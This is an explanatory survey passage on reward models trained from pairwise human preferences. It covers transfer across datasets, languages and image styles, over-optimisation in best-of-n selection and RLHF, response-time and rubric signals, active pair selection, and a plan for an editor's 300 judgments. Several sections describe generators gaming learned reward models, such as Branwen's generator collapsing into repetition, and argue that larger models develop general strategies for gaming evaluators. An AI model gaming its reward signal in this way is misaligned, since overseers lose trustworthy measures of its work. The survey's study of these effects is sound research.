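|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

The model trained on HelpSteer3 loses 18 points when tested on Anthropic's data, but only about 12 of those points are due to poor transfer. Even the model trained on Anthropic's own comparisons gets 72.6% there, so the pairs are harder to predict or the evaluators are less consistent. A fair measure of transfer compares models on the same test data, which means reading down a column of the table.

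Measured this way, the average loss was 5.2 points over 24 transfers, which covered two model families and included comparisons about harmlessness. Transfer didn't always lower the score. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety collection, the Llama model scored 89.3% when trained on the collection's own comparisons and 96.5% when trained on a different collection.

Le and colleagues say they can't separate the causes of these losses. Moving a model from one collection to another changes the prompts, the answers and the evaluator all at once. Preferred answers average 56 tokens (words or parts of words) in Anthropic's data and 389 in HelpSteer3. Anthropic's labels are people's choices between two answers, HelpSteer3's are graded preferences from several annotators, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4.

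*RMGAP* varies the audience while keeping the same candidate answers. For each of 1,097 tasks, language models wrote four answers in different styles, then four versions of the request, each suited to a different answer. One request about armed robbery is for a precise legal definition, while another is for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. Each request states the preference, so the reward model doesn't have to infer it from anyone's past choices. Even so, the best of 24 reward models picked the intended answer only 49.3% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Language models supplied the labels, and people inspected only a fifth of the tasks, so some of the choices counted as wrong may be reasonable.

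Training a judge on several subjects together can also fail to help it with others. In *RM-OPD* (2026), a judge trained on a mixture of three domains scored 58.1% on ordinary chat, down from 59.4% before training. Training a specialist for each domain and then combining what they had learned gave 61.0%. On creative writing, where the judge had to find the best of several answers, the model combining the specialists scored 5.3 points higher than the one trained on the mixture. LitBench's model also lost much of its accuracy on most other tests of writing.

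### Other languages

Changing the language usually affects a learned preference less than one might expect. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (2025) describes reward models trained on English comparisons from three Reddit forums and tested on machine translations into Korean, Thai and Chinese. Their accuracy was between 57% and 68%, compared with 51% to 60% for the untrained model. Training added 9 to 17 percentage points on a forum for simple explanations, but on a forum for science questions it added nothing in Korean and about 4 points in Thai and Chinese.

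The labels in all these tests came from the original Reddit voters. The results show how well the model predicts those votes from translated answers, not whether readers in Seoul or Bangkok would agree with them. The multilingual benchmark in *CroCo* (2026) has the same limit, since it consists of translations of RewardBench into 23 languages. Testing whether preferences carry over to another culture requires comparisons made by people from that culture.

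### Unconventional pictures

Some preferences learned from one style of image carry over to another. In *When Preference Labels Fall Short* (2026), an image generator learned by comparing real photographs with generated or altered versions, without human choices. In a user study, participants preferred its pictures to the original generator's 73.3% of the time for both anime and concept art, presumably because structure and coherence matter in drawings as well as photographs.

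A learned preference can carry over poorly when someone wants a picture that most people would dislike. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, wrote 300 requests for images with features such as clashing colours, poor lighting or negative emotions. They gave reward models two pictures, one made from the unusual request and one from an ordinary version of it, and tested whether the models picked the one that better fitted the unusual request. A large language model, checked against human ratings, supplied the right answers. HPSv3, which was trained on people's preferences between images, chose correctly 38.1% of the time. BLIP-L, which measures only how well a picture matches a text and was not trained on preferences, chose correctly 96.5% of the time.

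HPSv3 misjudged images because it had learned what people generally find attractive and applied it to users who had asked for something else, not because the requests were too hard to understand. When a request called for an angry face, it scored the angry picture above a happy one only 19% of the time. It also gave about 10,000 real paintings an average score of 5.9 and Munch's *The Scream* 5.2, while typical polished AI images score between 10 and 15.

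PickScore, another image reward model trained on preferences, did better, choosing correctly 85.1% of the time. Guo and colleagues attribute part of HPSv3's narrowness to the choice of annotators and training pairs. Annotators had to agree with professional artists 80% of the time to take part, and HPSv3's developers trained it only on pairs where confidence in the annotators' agreement exceeded 95%. As with the research proposals in *TASTE*, this filtering removed real differences of taste along with mistakes.

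## What happens when the model is used to select or produce new work?

Pairwise accuracy is an average over ordinary pairs, but an editor choosing one lead story needs the model to be right about the story it scores highest. That score is high partly because the story is good and partly because the model overrates it. The more stories the model ranks, the more it is likely to overrate the top one. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) calls this the winner's curse. Training a generator to write stories that the model scores highly is riskier still, because the generator can produce texts unlike any the editor compared.

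### The best of sixteen

Suppose the quality of stories, as the editor judges it, follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The model's score is a story's true quality plus an error, and the errors follow the same bell curve but are independent of quality. In half of all pairs, the gap in quality and the gap in error are in the same direction, so the model is right. In the other half, they are in opposite directions, and the model is right only if the quality gap is larger, which happens half the time. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 75%.

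If the editor read 16 stories herself, the best would on average be 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. The model's favourite has an average score of 2.50, because scores vary √2 times as much as quality. Quality and error contribute equally to that score, so the story's true quality is only 1.25 on average. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule when both averages are zero:

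expected quality = score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

With errors of this kind, choosing from more stories always helps. The story the model scores highest among all 600 unread stories would have an average quality of about 2.2, compared with 3.1 for the story the editor would pick.

### Rare blunders and features made to order

The model might also overrate one story in a hundred by 10 points, perhaps because of a phrase that happened to occur in several winners. Pairwise accuracy would then fall only from 75% to 74.5%, too small a change for most tests to detect. But the average quality of the model's pick from 16 stories would fall to 1.07, and that of its pick from 100 would fall from 1.77 to 0.77. A set of 100 stories has a 63% chance of containing at least one overrated story, and when it does, the model picks an overrated story almost regardless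 of its quality.

Heavy-tailed errors are worse, because extreme values are common enough that a wider search keeps finding larger errors. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if such errors are independent of quality and have a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the items that reach the required score eventually falls back to the average of all items as that score rises. If the errors are independent and their tails are light enough, average quality keeps rising instead, provided that quality has no upper limit.

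Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores that two reward models gave to tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. Most sets of scores roughly followed a bell curve, though one was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings also found no enormous scores. This suggests that the models' errors have light tails, but the researchers' reassuring result also assumes that the errors don't depend on quality, and they think the errors probably do.

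A generator can also exploit a feature that the model rewards too much. Suppose the editor enjoys sensory detail up to a point, so that d units of it add d − d²/8 to a story's quality. The submitted stories contain between 0 and 2 units, a range in which more detail is always better, and the model learns to add 0.75 to the predicted quality for each unit.

| Units of detail | Added to the score | Added to true quality |
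|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | 6 | 0 |
| 12 | 9 | −6 |

Testing on held-out pairs of submitted stories would not reveal the problem, because none of those stories contains 12 units of detail. A generator can add as much detail, length or flattery as the score rewards.

When LitBench's scoring model ranked machine-written stories, crowd workers only slightly preferred its top choices to its bottom ones. If the model's errors had followed the simple bell curve described above, the top choice should have been better than the bottom one nearly every time. Differences in taste may explain some of the shortfall, but its size suggests that the model also scored the generated stories badly.

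### One listener's 7,400 comparisons

*GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* describes the writer Gwern Branwen's attempt in late 2019 to train a generator on his own taste, using code that Ziegler and colleagues had just released. He began with poetry but gave up after a few rounds because the poems were slow to judge and each went wrong in a different way. For music, he used a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2 trained on folk tunes written as letters and numbers.

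Branwen, the only evaluator, listened to about ten seconds of each of two generated tunes and chose the better one. He trained a preference model on his choices, then trained the generator for up to a day to raise the scores that model gave its tunes. He compared some of the new tunes, added those choices to the rest, and repeated the process. In about 23 rounds he recorded 7,429 comparisons of music, a slight overcount because he entered each tie as two opposite choices. The listening took more than 40 hours.

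The generator kept collapsing into repetition, sometimes playing one note for most of a tune. Branwen disliked these tunes, but the preference model scored them highly. He had expected it to learn easily that repetition was a fault. He wrote a long list of repetitive patterns so that a program could mark any tune containing them as a loser, but later runs produced new patterns. When he held the generator closer to its original behaviour, it still collapsed, but suddenly after a long steady period rather than gradually.

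He stopped the final run before it collapsed and compared its tunes blind with the original generator's. The tuned version won 93 of 210 comparisons, or 44.3%, although his page gives 46%. The margin of error is about seven points either way, so the tuning may have made no difference or made the music slightly worse, but a substantial improvement is unlikely.

Branwen concluded that the preference model had not learned enough from his choices. Ziegler and colleagues had used 60,000 choices for summarising, and he thought music might need far more. The texts in each of their pairs also shared a beginning, so each choice gave information about a small difference, while his pairs were unrelated tunes. He compared using pairs with a shared beginning to studying identical twins instead of strangers.

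He also came to doubt his automatic judgments, which made up about 18,000 of the 25,508 comparisons in the final data and may have taught the model to recognise faulty notation instead of good music. The model learned little from the new rounds, because once the generator had found one tune with a high score, nothing made it search for another, so a day of computing might produce many copies of a single mistake.

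Stronger base models have removed part of this difficulty. A current model can recognise or avoid a tune that repeats one note, so the evaluator can devote more comparisons to taste. In 2023, Branwen considered how he would retry the poetry. He would first fine-tune GPT-3.5 on a small collection of excellent poems, and would collect new ratings only after trying that and other ways of using existing poems. But a stronger base model still has to learn a particular listener's preferences, and a generator can still exploit subtler errors.

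### Choosing among revisions

Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, had more success with less data. Their Writing Quality Reward Model learned from paragraphs that a language model had written and professional writers had edited, so the evaluator is a group of trained writers. They assumed that each edited version was better than its original, and used 1,000 such pairs for training, together with quality scores from 1 to 10 for both versions. The two paragraphs in a pair share much of their text, which gives the model the kind of close comparison that Branwen's data lacked.

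The best version of the model averaged 74.3% across five tests of writing quality, but its scores varied widely. It was right 99.8% of the time when one paragraph was by an acclaimed author and the other was a machine imitation, a test on which a detector of AI-written text scored 100%. The model scored 51.0% on creative-writing votes from Chatbot Arena. Without the machine-imitation test, its average was 67.9%.

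To test selection, Chakrabarty and colleagues took 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1. Language models trained on the writers' edits produced 20 revisions of each draft, and the researchers discarded any revision that scored below the draft. For each draft, three of nine professional writers then ranked the original, a random remaining revision and the highest-scoring revision from 1 (best) to 3.

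| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| Highest-scoring revision | 1.58 |
| Random revision | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

Most of the improvement came from selection, since a random revision was only slightly better than the draft. Even the random revisions had passed the model's filter, so the benefit of selection may be larger than the gap between the first two rows. The experts agreed with the model's preference 66% of the time overall, and 72.2% when the scores differed by more than one point. An individual expert agreed 55% of the time when the gap was half a point or less, and 80% when it was more than three points.

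This was mild optimisation, because the model chose among only 20 revisions of one draft, and the program that wrote them had not trained on the model's scores. The results support using the model to pick a revision, but they don't show that a generator could train against it for thousands of steps without learning to produce work that the model overrates.

### The over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how the quality of a chatbot's answers changes as they are optimised against a learned reward model. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the evaluator. They trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on up to 90,000 of its pairwise choices. They then optimised the chatbot's answers against a small model's scores and used the large model to check whether the answers had really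 improved.

They optimised either by picking the best of n answers or by training the chatbot through reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. They measured how far the output had drifted from the original chatbot's with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. For the best of n answers, it is

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

This gives 1.8 for the best of 16 and 5.9 for the best of 1,000. If d is the square root of KL, the true improvement followed these formulas:

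best of n: improvement = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: improvement = d(α − β log d)

α describes the initial gain, and β describes how strongly the small model's errors reduce it as drift grows. For the best of n, quality peaks when d is α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero when d reaches α/β. The small model's scores keep rising past the peak, so they don't show that quality is falling. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula using results up to n = 1,000, and it accurately predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

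Independent, normally distributed errors can't explain the fall, because quality would then keep rising with the score. The researchers attribute the fall mainly to answers outside the range of the training comparisons, where a rule such as "longer is better" stops working. Larger reward models had a smaller β, and more comparisons also helped. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, models of every size did little better than chance. Chakrabarty and colleagues' success with 1,000 edited pairs suggests that this threshold depends on the task and the kind of pair.

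### Do the curves still hold?

The rise and fall also appears when a chatbot is trained directly on people's choices, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula fitted this case well, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Correcting for length did not remove the problem and may have made it worse.

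But an imperfect score doesn't always produce that curve. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a model that adds the same amount to every score, which leaves the ranking unchanged, so the same work is selected. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* describes four possible curves, in which quality rises throughout, falls throughout, rises and then falls, or falls and then rises. In the earlier example with rare blunders, average quality rises until the model is choosing from about 25 stories, falls until about 200, and then rises again because the model can choose the best of several overrated stories.

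Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the experiment with newer models and asked how the best achievable result depends on the number of comparisons. The evaluator was again a reward model, this time with 70 billion parameters, and the models learning from it had between 0.6 and 4 billion. Their theory gives an upper limit:

improvement ≤ σ√(2 × the smaller of KL and log(1 + 2pM))

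In this formula, σ is the spread of true quality, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all possible answers that suit a given prompt. The theory assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so comparisons give no information about answers outside the compared pairs. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and even a perfect learner could only pick the best relevant one among them. Beyond a certain point, more drift therefore can't help without more data.

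The limit rises very slowly with the number of comparisons, M. If every answer is relevant, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit by about 37%. The experiment covered that range and chose from up to 8,192 answers. The peak improvement closely followed the square root of log M. A plain logarithm fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is uncertain, but growth in proportion to M clearly didn't fit. The pattern held when the researchers added random noise that changed a third of the labels.

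Gao and colleagues' main finding from 2022 still holds for newer models, although the exact curve varies. None of these curves measures the gap between a simulated evaluator and a person, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human choices to future work. Gao and colleagues also warned that their formulas might fail for a generator that can deliberately manipulate the score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that as models scale, they move from isolated tricks to general strategies for gaming the evaluator.

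### Limiting drift

The usual safeguard during training is a KL penalty, which discourages the generator from moving far from its original behaviour. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, runs with the penalty reached the same true quality at each level of drift as runs without it, so the penalty worked like stopping early. The researchers warned that this could depend on their settings.

Limiting drift also fails when errors are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original generator writes a worthless text once in a million attempts, and an error gives that text a score of 1,000,000. A tuned generator that writes it once in a thousand attempts raises its average score by about 1,000. Its KL is about 0.006, far below the 1.8 for the best of 16, because 99.9% of its output is unchanged. Kwa and colleagues prove that with heavy-tailed scores, a generator can achieve any average score with arbitrarily little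 drift. Capping the score would prevent this.

### Combining several models

Averaging several preference models reduces the errors they don't share. In the example with bell-curve errors, averaging four models with independent errors raises pairwise accuracy from 75% to 85%, and the true quality of the top-scoring piece out of 16 from 1.25 to 1.58. If half of each model's error variance is common to all four, that quality reaches only 1.39. Models trained on the same editor's 200 choices would probably share many errors, such as a preference for any feature that happened to be common among the pieces she chose.

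*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) proposed such combinations as a remedy. According to *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), later work found that they reduce the problem without eliminating it. A more cautious version uses the lowest score any model gives, so a text scores well only if every model rates it highly. This protects against an error in one model but not against an error they all share.

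### Returning to the evaluator

New comparisons of the generator's latest output can correct shared mistakes, because they come from the evaluator and concern the texts that the model now overrates. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit of dividing the same total drift into k rounds, with a new reward model for each:

extra improvement = βd log k

Going from one round to four adds as much as going from four to 16. The estimate assumes α and β stay the same in every round and leaves the loss from ordinary noise unchanged.

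*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested four rounds of training a new reward model and then the generator, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model as the evaluator. Over-optimisation shrank from round to round, but for most methods the gains faded after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth. Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far worked much better than using only the latest round's. Restarting the generator from its original version each round was safer, because a generator that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from early mistakes.

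Branwen also collected new comparisons after each round, but 23 rounds were not enough. New comparisons help most when the new output contains many different kinds of mistake, and the output of his collapsed generators often contained only one kind.

More simply, an editor choosing from a fixed pile of stories can read the model's favourites before publishing any. In the bell-curve example, the model's top choice among the 600 stories averages about 2.2 in quality. If the model instead picks a shortlist of 20 and the editor chooses the best of them without error, her choice averages about 3.0, close to the 3.1 she would get by reading all 600. If the model also overrated one story in a hundred by 10 points, about six of the 20 places would go to those stories, but she could reject the bad ones when she read them.

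## What can be collected besides the bare choice?

The editor may spend half an hour reading two stories, yet her choice between them gives at most one bit of information. While she remembers both well, she could also record how much better the winner is or why it won. She could also spend the half-hour on a more informative pair. Each addition takes time, so it should improve the model more than using that time for extra comparisons would.

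### Preference strength from indirect signals

People tend to choose faster when one option is clearly better, so a website that logs response times may already have a rough measure of preference strength. But some people read slowly and some texts are long. A choice that took ten seconds may be a strong preference from a slow reader or a weak one from a fast reader. ResponseRank, the method of Kaufmann and colleagues, therefore compares response times only within groups where they mean roughly the same thing:

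1. Sort the comparisons into groups, for example one group per annotator.
2. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
3. Add a dummy entry at the bottom of each ranking, with a score gap fixed at zero.
4. Train the network so that the gaps between winners' and losers' scores follow that ranking.

The last step uses the Plackett–Luce model, which extends the Bradley–Terry model to rankings by treating a ranking as a series of picks. The chance of picking an entry next is exp(its gap) divided by the sum of exp(gap) over the entries still left. Suppose the editor made three choices in 4, 9 and 30 seconds, and the network gives them gaps of 2, 1 and 0.5. The chance of this ranking is then 0.58 × 0.51 × 0.62, or 18%. Swapping the gaps of the fastest and slowest choices would lower it to 3%. Ordinary Bradley–Terry training would score both versions equally, because they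 contain the same three gaps and the network favours the editor's choice in all three comparisons.

The dummy entry makes the network learn which option won, as well as by how much, because if it scores the winner below the loser, the gap is negative and falls below the dummy. In a group with only one comparison, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, so choices without a recorded time can go into the same training data.

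Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning*, make a stronger assumption. In one version of their model, the average response time shrinks exponentially as the gap in value grows, with a separate baseline for each person's speed. They also used eye tracking to record how long 30 people looked at each feature of competing phone contracts, and treated longer looks as a sign that a feature mattered. Adding both signals brought the models closer to people's actual preferences. The eye-tracking measure works for a table of contract terms, where each feature has its own place, but a feature such as plot has no single place in a story.

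In simulations, ResponseRank matched the Bradley–Terry model's performance using 61–83% as many comparisons. The simulated people answered faster when their preferences were stronger, so these tests show only that the method can use response times where they reflect preference strength. A rival method that predicted response times from a fixed formula, ignoring differences in people's speed, did worse than a method that didn't use response times.

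Response times didn't help on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers judged by 227 crowdworkers. The workers had also filled in ratings and written justifications, which probably obscured the link between time and preference. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better signal. Using it raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over the Bradley–Terry model, and matched that model's final result with about 30% fewer pairs.

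A developer who already has four judgments of every pair gets that saving, but collecting them for this purpose would take far more work than it saved. Agreement, like a win rate, can be high even when the difference is trivial. A single editor has no colleagues' votes, and could only approximate them by judging the same pair several times.

### Asking for strength directly

The MultiPref workers also said whether each preference was slight or clear. Using these answers in ResponseRank raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by only 0.6 points, which is well within the variation expected by chance. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because people report strength unreliably and because the method can learn only from groups that contain both slight and clear preferences.

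Other evidence is more favourable. The chatbot users who judged pairs twice were more consistent about their strong preferences, and Whitfill and Slocum's labellers needed little extra time to name useful sums of money. Marking each choice "slightly better" or "clearly better" takes the editor one more click. Even if the marks don't improve training, they will show whether the model's mistakes are on pairs where she has a clear preference.

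### Choosing which pairs to ask about

Active selection means using the answers so far to choose the next question. Suppose the editor has preferred story A to B and A to C, and each choice had an 80% chance of matching her underlying preference. If all six orders of the three stories were equally likely at the start, the orders A, B, C and A, C, B now each have a probability of 38%, and the other four share the remaining 24%.

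She could compare B with C next, or repeat A against B. The model gives B and C equal chances of being chosen, so comparing them would provide 0.28 bits of information, the most that any choice can provide at her level of reliability. The model already gives A a 71% chance of being chosen over B again, so repeating that comparison would provide only half as much, 0.14 bits.

But an unpredictable answer isn't always informative. If she had compared B and C 20 times and chosen each ten times, the next answer would still be unpredictable. But the earlier answers would already have shown that the two Bradley–Terry scores are close, so another comparison would add very little information.

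*Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compares six ways of choosing pairs. A Bayesian model keeps a range of plausible scores for each item instead of a single best estimate, which shows which orders are still in doubt. The simplest active rule picks the pair whose order is most uncertain. Three others simulate both possible answers for every pair and pick the one with the greatest expected benefit, such as a large change in the ranking or a clearer separation between scores. Of the remaining two, one picks pairs at random and the other avoids repeating pairs.

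The researchers used an example with five items to argue for looking ahead. A and B are probably the best two, but their order is unknown, and E has lost to both. C and E have never been compared. The simple rule might select C and E merely because there is no data on that pair, although C will probably win. Comparing A and B would do more to settle the ranking.

In their simulations, with 5 to 25 items and 5 to 30 comparisons per item, the simple rule nevertheless recovered the ranking best at low and moderate noise. The rule based on separation did best at the highest noise level. One of the look-ahead rules ranked last of the six, behind random selection, so a more elaborate rule can waste an evaluator's time.

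At the moderate noise level, a judge picks the truly better item in roughly 90% of random pairs, and at the highest level, roughly 81%. Jayasinghe and colleagues regard the moderate level as closer to real conditions. But the chatbot users' repeated choices implied an accuracy of about 80%, so the highest level may be more realistic for matters of taste.

The simulations also showed that a ranking can stay accurate despite many bad answers. With ten items and 100 comparisons at moderate noise, replacing 30% of the outcomes with coin tosses left the median error unchanged, at about 4% of pairs in the wrong order. The paper suggests that coin tosses could replace some expensive human judgments, but leaving out those comparisons would save as much without adding noise.

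Random pairs work as well as adaptively chosen ones, or better, in several situations. In the GCSE experiment they did slightly better against outside measures, and they don't inflate the reliability statistic as adaptive pairing does. They are also better for testing, because test pairs should resemble the choices the model will be used for, and deliberately difficult pairs don't. After a few dozen comparisons, a network's uncertainty estimates are probably still too poor to use for selecting good questions.

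Mixing active and random selection of pairs is a reasonable compromise. In one simulation with 15 items, the simple active rule had selected only 49% of the possible pairs after 450 comparisons. Choosing the pair at random for a fifth of the comparisons raised this to 72% and made little difference to accuracy. Random selection also protects against a model that is confidently wrong about pairs the active rule never selects.

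### Extracting written principles from choices

Reasons can narrow down the explanations for a choice, but writing them takes time, so several methods try to recover the reasons from the choices alone. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose rules that would explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". A program groups similar rules and keeps one from each group. The language model then applies each remaining rule to all the comparisons, and the program drops rules that don't help or that apply to fewer than 10% of pairs. The best few become a short "constitution" that another model can use to judge new pairs.

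The researchers tested the rules on unseen choices, using people's preferences between chatbot answers. A language model without any rules already agreed with most of these preferences, and adding the extracted rules didn't increase the agreement. The researchers then reversed every label, so that the answer people had rejected counted as the winner. With rules extracted from 324 reversed pairs, GPT-4o correctly predicted the winner in 61% of another 324, compared with 34% without rules.

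This shows that the method can find and apply an unusual standard, but not that it captures much detail. A judge that reversed its usual verdict every time would have scored about 66%. The researchers also wrote personal constitutions for two Chatbot Arena users, from 9 and 12 choices. Each constitution improved predictions of its own user's choices and did poorly on the other user's, but because there was so little data, the researchers tested the constitutions on the same choices they had used to write them.

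*What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) starts from the differences between the answers, not from guesses about the reasons for a choice. A small neural network reduces the difference between two answers to a list of 32 features, of which about four are active in any one pair. A language model then describes each feature in words, such as "uses emojis", based on five pairs in which the feature is strong. The researchers keep the description only if it also fits other pairs. A statistical model estimates how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being chosen, with length held constant.

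The first two steps need no human choices, so the editor could run them before judging anything. For example, if none of her pairs contained one sad ending and one happy ending, her choices could not show which she prefers, and she could change the pairs before she starts.

Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the choices could be predicted. AUC is the chance that a model gives the first answer higher odds of winning in a random pair where that answer won than in a random pair where it lost. Guessing gives 0.5. Across seven datasets, the features averaged 0.672 and an ordinary reward model reached 0.766, so the features recovered about two thirds of the reward model's advantage over guessing. But the predictions used the numerical features, not the written descriptions, so they don't show how well a reader could predict the choices from the descriptions alone.

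The researchers also had 5,000 choices for which annotators had written their own reasons. A language model judged that at least one active feature matched the annotator's reason in 60.4% of cases, compared with 33.3% for features that were not active in the pair. The active features were informative, but a third of the reasons matched inactive features chosen at random, which shows how easily a general statement can sound right.

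### Rubrics, and how to test them

A rubric is a list of written criteria for judging a piece of work. Recent methods derive rubrics from preference pairs and differ mainly in how they reject bad criteria. *CDRRM* (2026) describes how the chosen and rejected answers differ, writes a rubric from those differences, and keeps the rubric only if a judge using it picks the same answer. This test is weak on its own, because a meaningless rubric would pass about half the time. *Preference-Aware Rubric Learning for Personalized Evaluation* (2026) checks each criterion against many examples from one user's history and drops those that fail the check. This is closer to what the editor needs. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) builds a shared bank of criteria, with particular attention to pairs whose two answers are hard to tell apart.

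*Auto-Rubric* (2025) tests criteria on held-out pairs and measures three things: how often a criterion favours one answer, how often it is right when it does, and how much it adds to the accuracy of the whole set of criteria. The first two can differ greatly. Findeis and colleagues searched several datasets for biases, and in one of them a preference for numbered lists matched 73% of the choices to which it applied, but it applied to only 12% of pairs. A judge that followed this rule and guessed on the remaining pairs would be right about 53% of the time.

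Held-out pairs matter especially when a program has tried many criteria. Suppose a language model proposes 400 criteria unrelated to the editor's taste, and each one predicts her choice in 20 pairs. About eight of them would match at least 15 of her 20 choices by chance, and each of those eight would probably come with a convincing explanation.

Better results from a rubric don't prove that it describes the evaluator, either. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) adds new criteria while a chatbot is in training, by comparing pairs of its answers. Chatbots trained this way scored up to 8 points higher on standard benchmarks than those trained on human-written criteria alone. The higher scores are evidence that the chatbots improved, but they don't show that the added criteria help predict one person's choices.

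### Letting the evaluator correct the reasons

The evaluator can also check a proposed reason more quickly than she could write one. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in *From Weights to Words* with 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films, each making 20 choices. A language model had first identified ten dimensions for each task, such as emotional depth and humour for films, and a separate model learned each person's weights on those dimensions.

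The dimensions helped even without any feedback. A model trained on all but one of a person's choices predicted the remaining one more accurately with these dimensions than with ten random ones, by 8.1 points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films. Ten dimensions chosen by a standard statistical method did about as well for films and slightly worse for dilemmas. So the gain comes largely from having a few sensible dimensions, and putting them into words doesn't reduce accuracy.

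Two other groups saw three proposed reasons after every choice. One group could keep or remove each reason, and the other could correct it on a five-level scale from "skip" to "love". The table shows how much accuracy changed compared with using the same dimensions and choices without the feedback.

| | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Keep or remove | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Correct on a scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

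People in all four cells preferred the summary of their taste that used their feedback. This was true even of the people who kept or removed reasons for films, though their feedback didn't improve predictions at all. An evaluator's approval of a description is therefore weak evidence that the description predicts her choices. In Prolific's blind test in HUMAINE, convincing explanations even made predictions worse.

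Feedback helped most when the model had seen only a few choices, and its advantage shrank as the model saw more. The experiments compared equal numbers of choices, not equal amounts of time, so they don't show whether a few more choices would have helped as much. Where items take a long time to read, as stories do, checking three reasons probably takes less time than making more choices. *Pragmatic Feature Preferences* makes the related point that what a reason leaves out is also informative. If someone says they prefer a mushroom for its colour and shape, they probably don't care about its weight.

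### Comparisons or ratings from the same people

Studies that give the same people both comparisons and ratings could show which is the better use of an evaluator's time, but there is little evidence. In the small survey by Bethi and colleagues, a comparison took less than half as long as a rating.

The correlation between people was about 30% lower for direct comparisons than for choices the researchers derived from ratings. Part of the difference may arise because the conversion left out ties, which removed some of the hardest pairs. With five people and so few judgments each, the result is also very uncertain. It concerns agreement between people, while the editor needs to know how consistent her own judgments are.

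Shah and colleagues' larger study gave the two tasks to different people, and Bethi and colleagues trained their models on pairs computed from ratings. Neither study establishes which kind of judgment would produce the better model of one person's taste.

For long texts, reading time matters more than answering time. The editor has to read only one story to give a rating, but two to compare a new pair. She can reduce the reading per comparison by comparing all ten pairs among five stories. This takes five readings instead of 20, though the ten answers overlap, since ranking five stories takes only 6.9 bits. If she edits stories anyway, comparing the original with the edited version requires no extra reading.

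### A plan for 300 judgments

Suppose the editor can start again with time for 300 judgments. She first divides the stories into training and test sets, so that no story appears in both.

| Judgments | Pairs | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Random training pairs, including pairs from different themes | Learn her general standard |
| 50 | Training pairs, four fifths chosen by active selection and one fifth at random | Settle what the model is unsure about |
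| 80 | Random pairs of test stories | Measure accuracy |
| 50 | Repeats of test pairs, at least two weeks later and in reverse order | Measure her consistency |
| 20 | New pairs, chosen after training | Look for a false cue |

If each training story appears in three pairs and each test story in two, she needs to read 100 stories for training and 80 for testing, plus up to 40 for the last 20 pairs. The total is at most 220 stories, not counting rereading for the repeats, compared with 500 if no story appeared in more than one pair. For every pair, she marks the winner as slightly or clearly better and notes whether she would publish each story. Her publishing decisions give the model a threshold, which choices alone can't provide. She also explains her choice in one sentence for 30 of the training pairs, before seeing any reasons that a language model proposes.

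With 80 test pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points either way, or slightly more because stories appear twice. A model that guessed would get 48 or more right only about 5% of the time, so if the model scores below 48, she has no good evidence that it learned anything.

A model could beat chance without learning anything about her, so she should run the same test on a rule that always picks the longer story and on a language model that hasn't seen her choices. If the model trained on her choices and the one that hasn't seen them disagree on 24 of the 80 pairs, the trained model would need to be right on at least 17 of those for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level. If it is right on only 13, her training pairs may have added nothing to the other model's general ability to judge stories.

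The evaluator's repeated choices show whether errors come from her or from the model. If she chooses the same way both times on 40 of the 50 repeated pairs, even an ideal model would miss some of those 40, because she can make the same slip twice or choose at random both times. It should still get about 35 to 39 of them right, depending on how much her certainty varies between pairs. A model that gets only 26 right has missed part of her standard, because her inconsistency can't account for that many errors. But if she repeats only 30 of the 50 choices, the highest agreement any model could be expected to reach is between 60% and 72%, so a model that scores 65% may have learned nearly everything it could.

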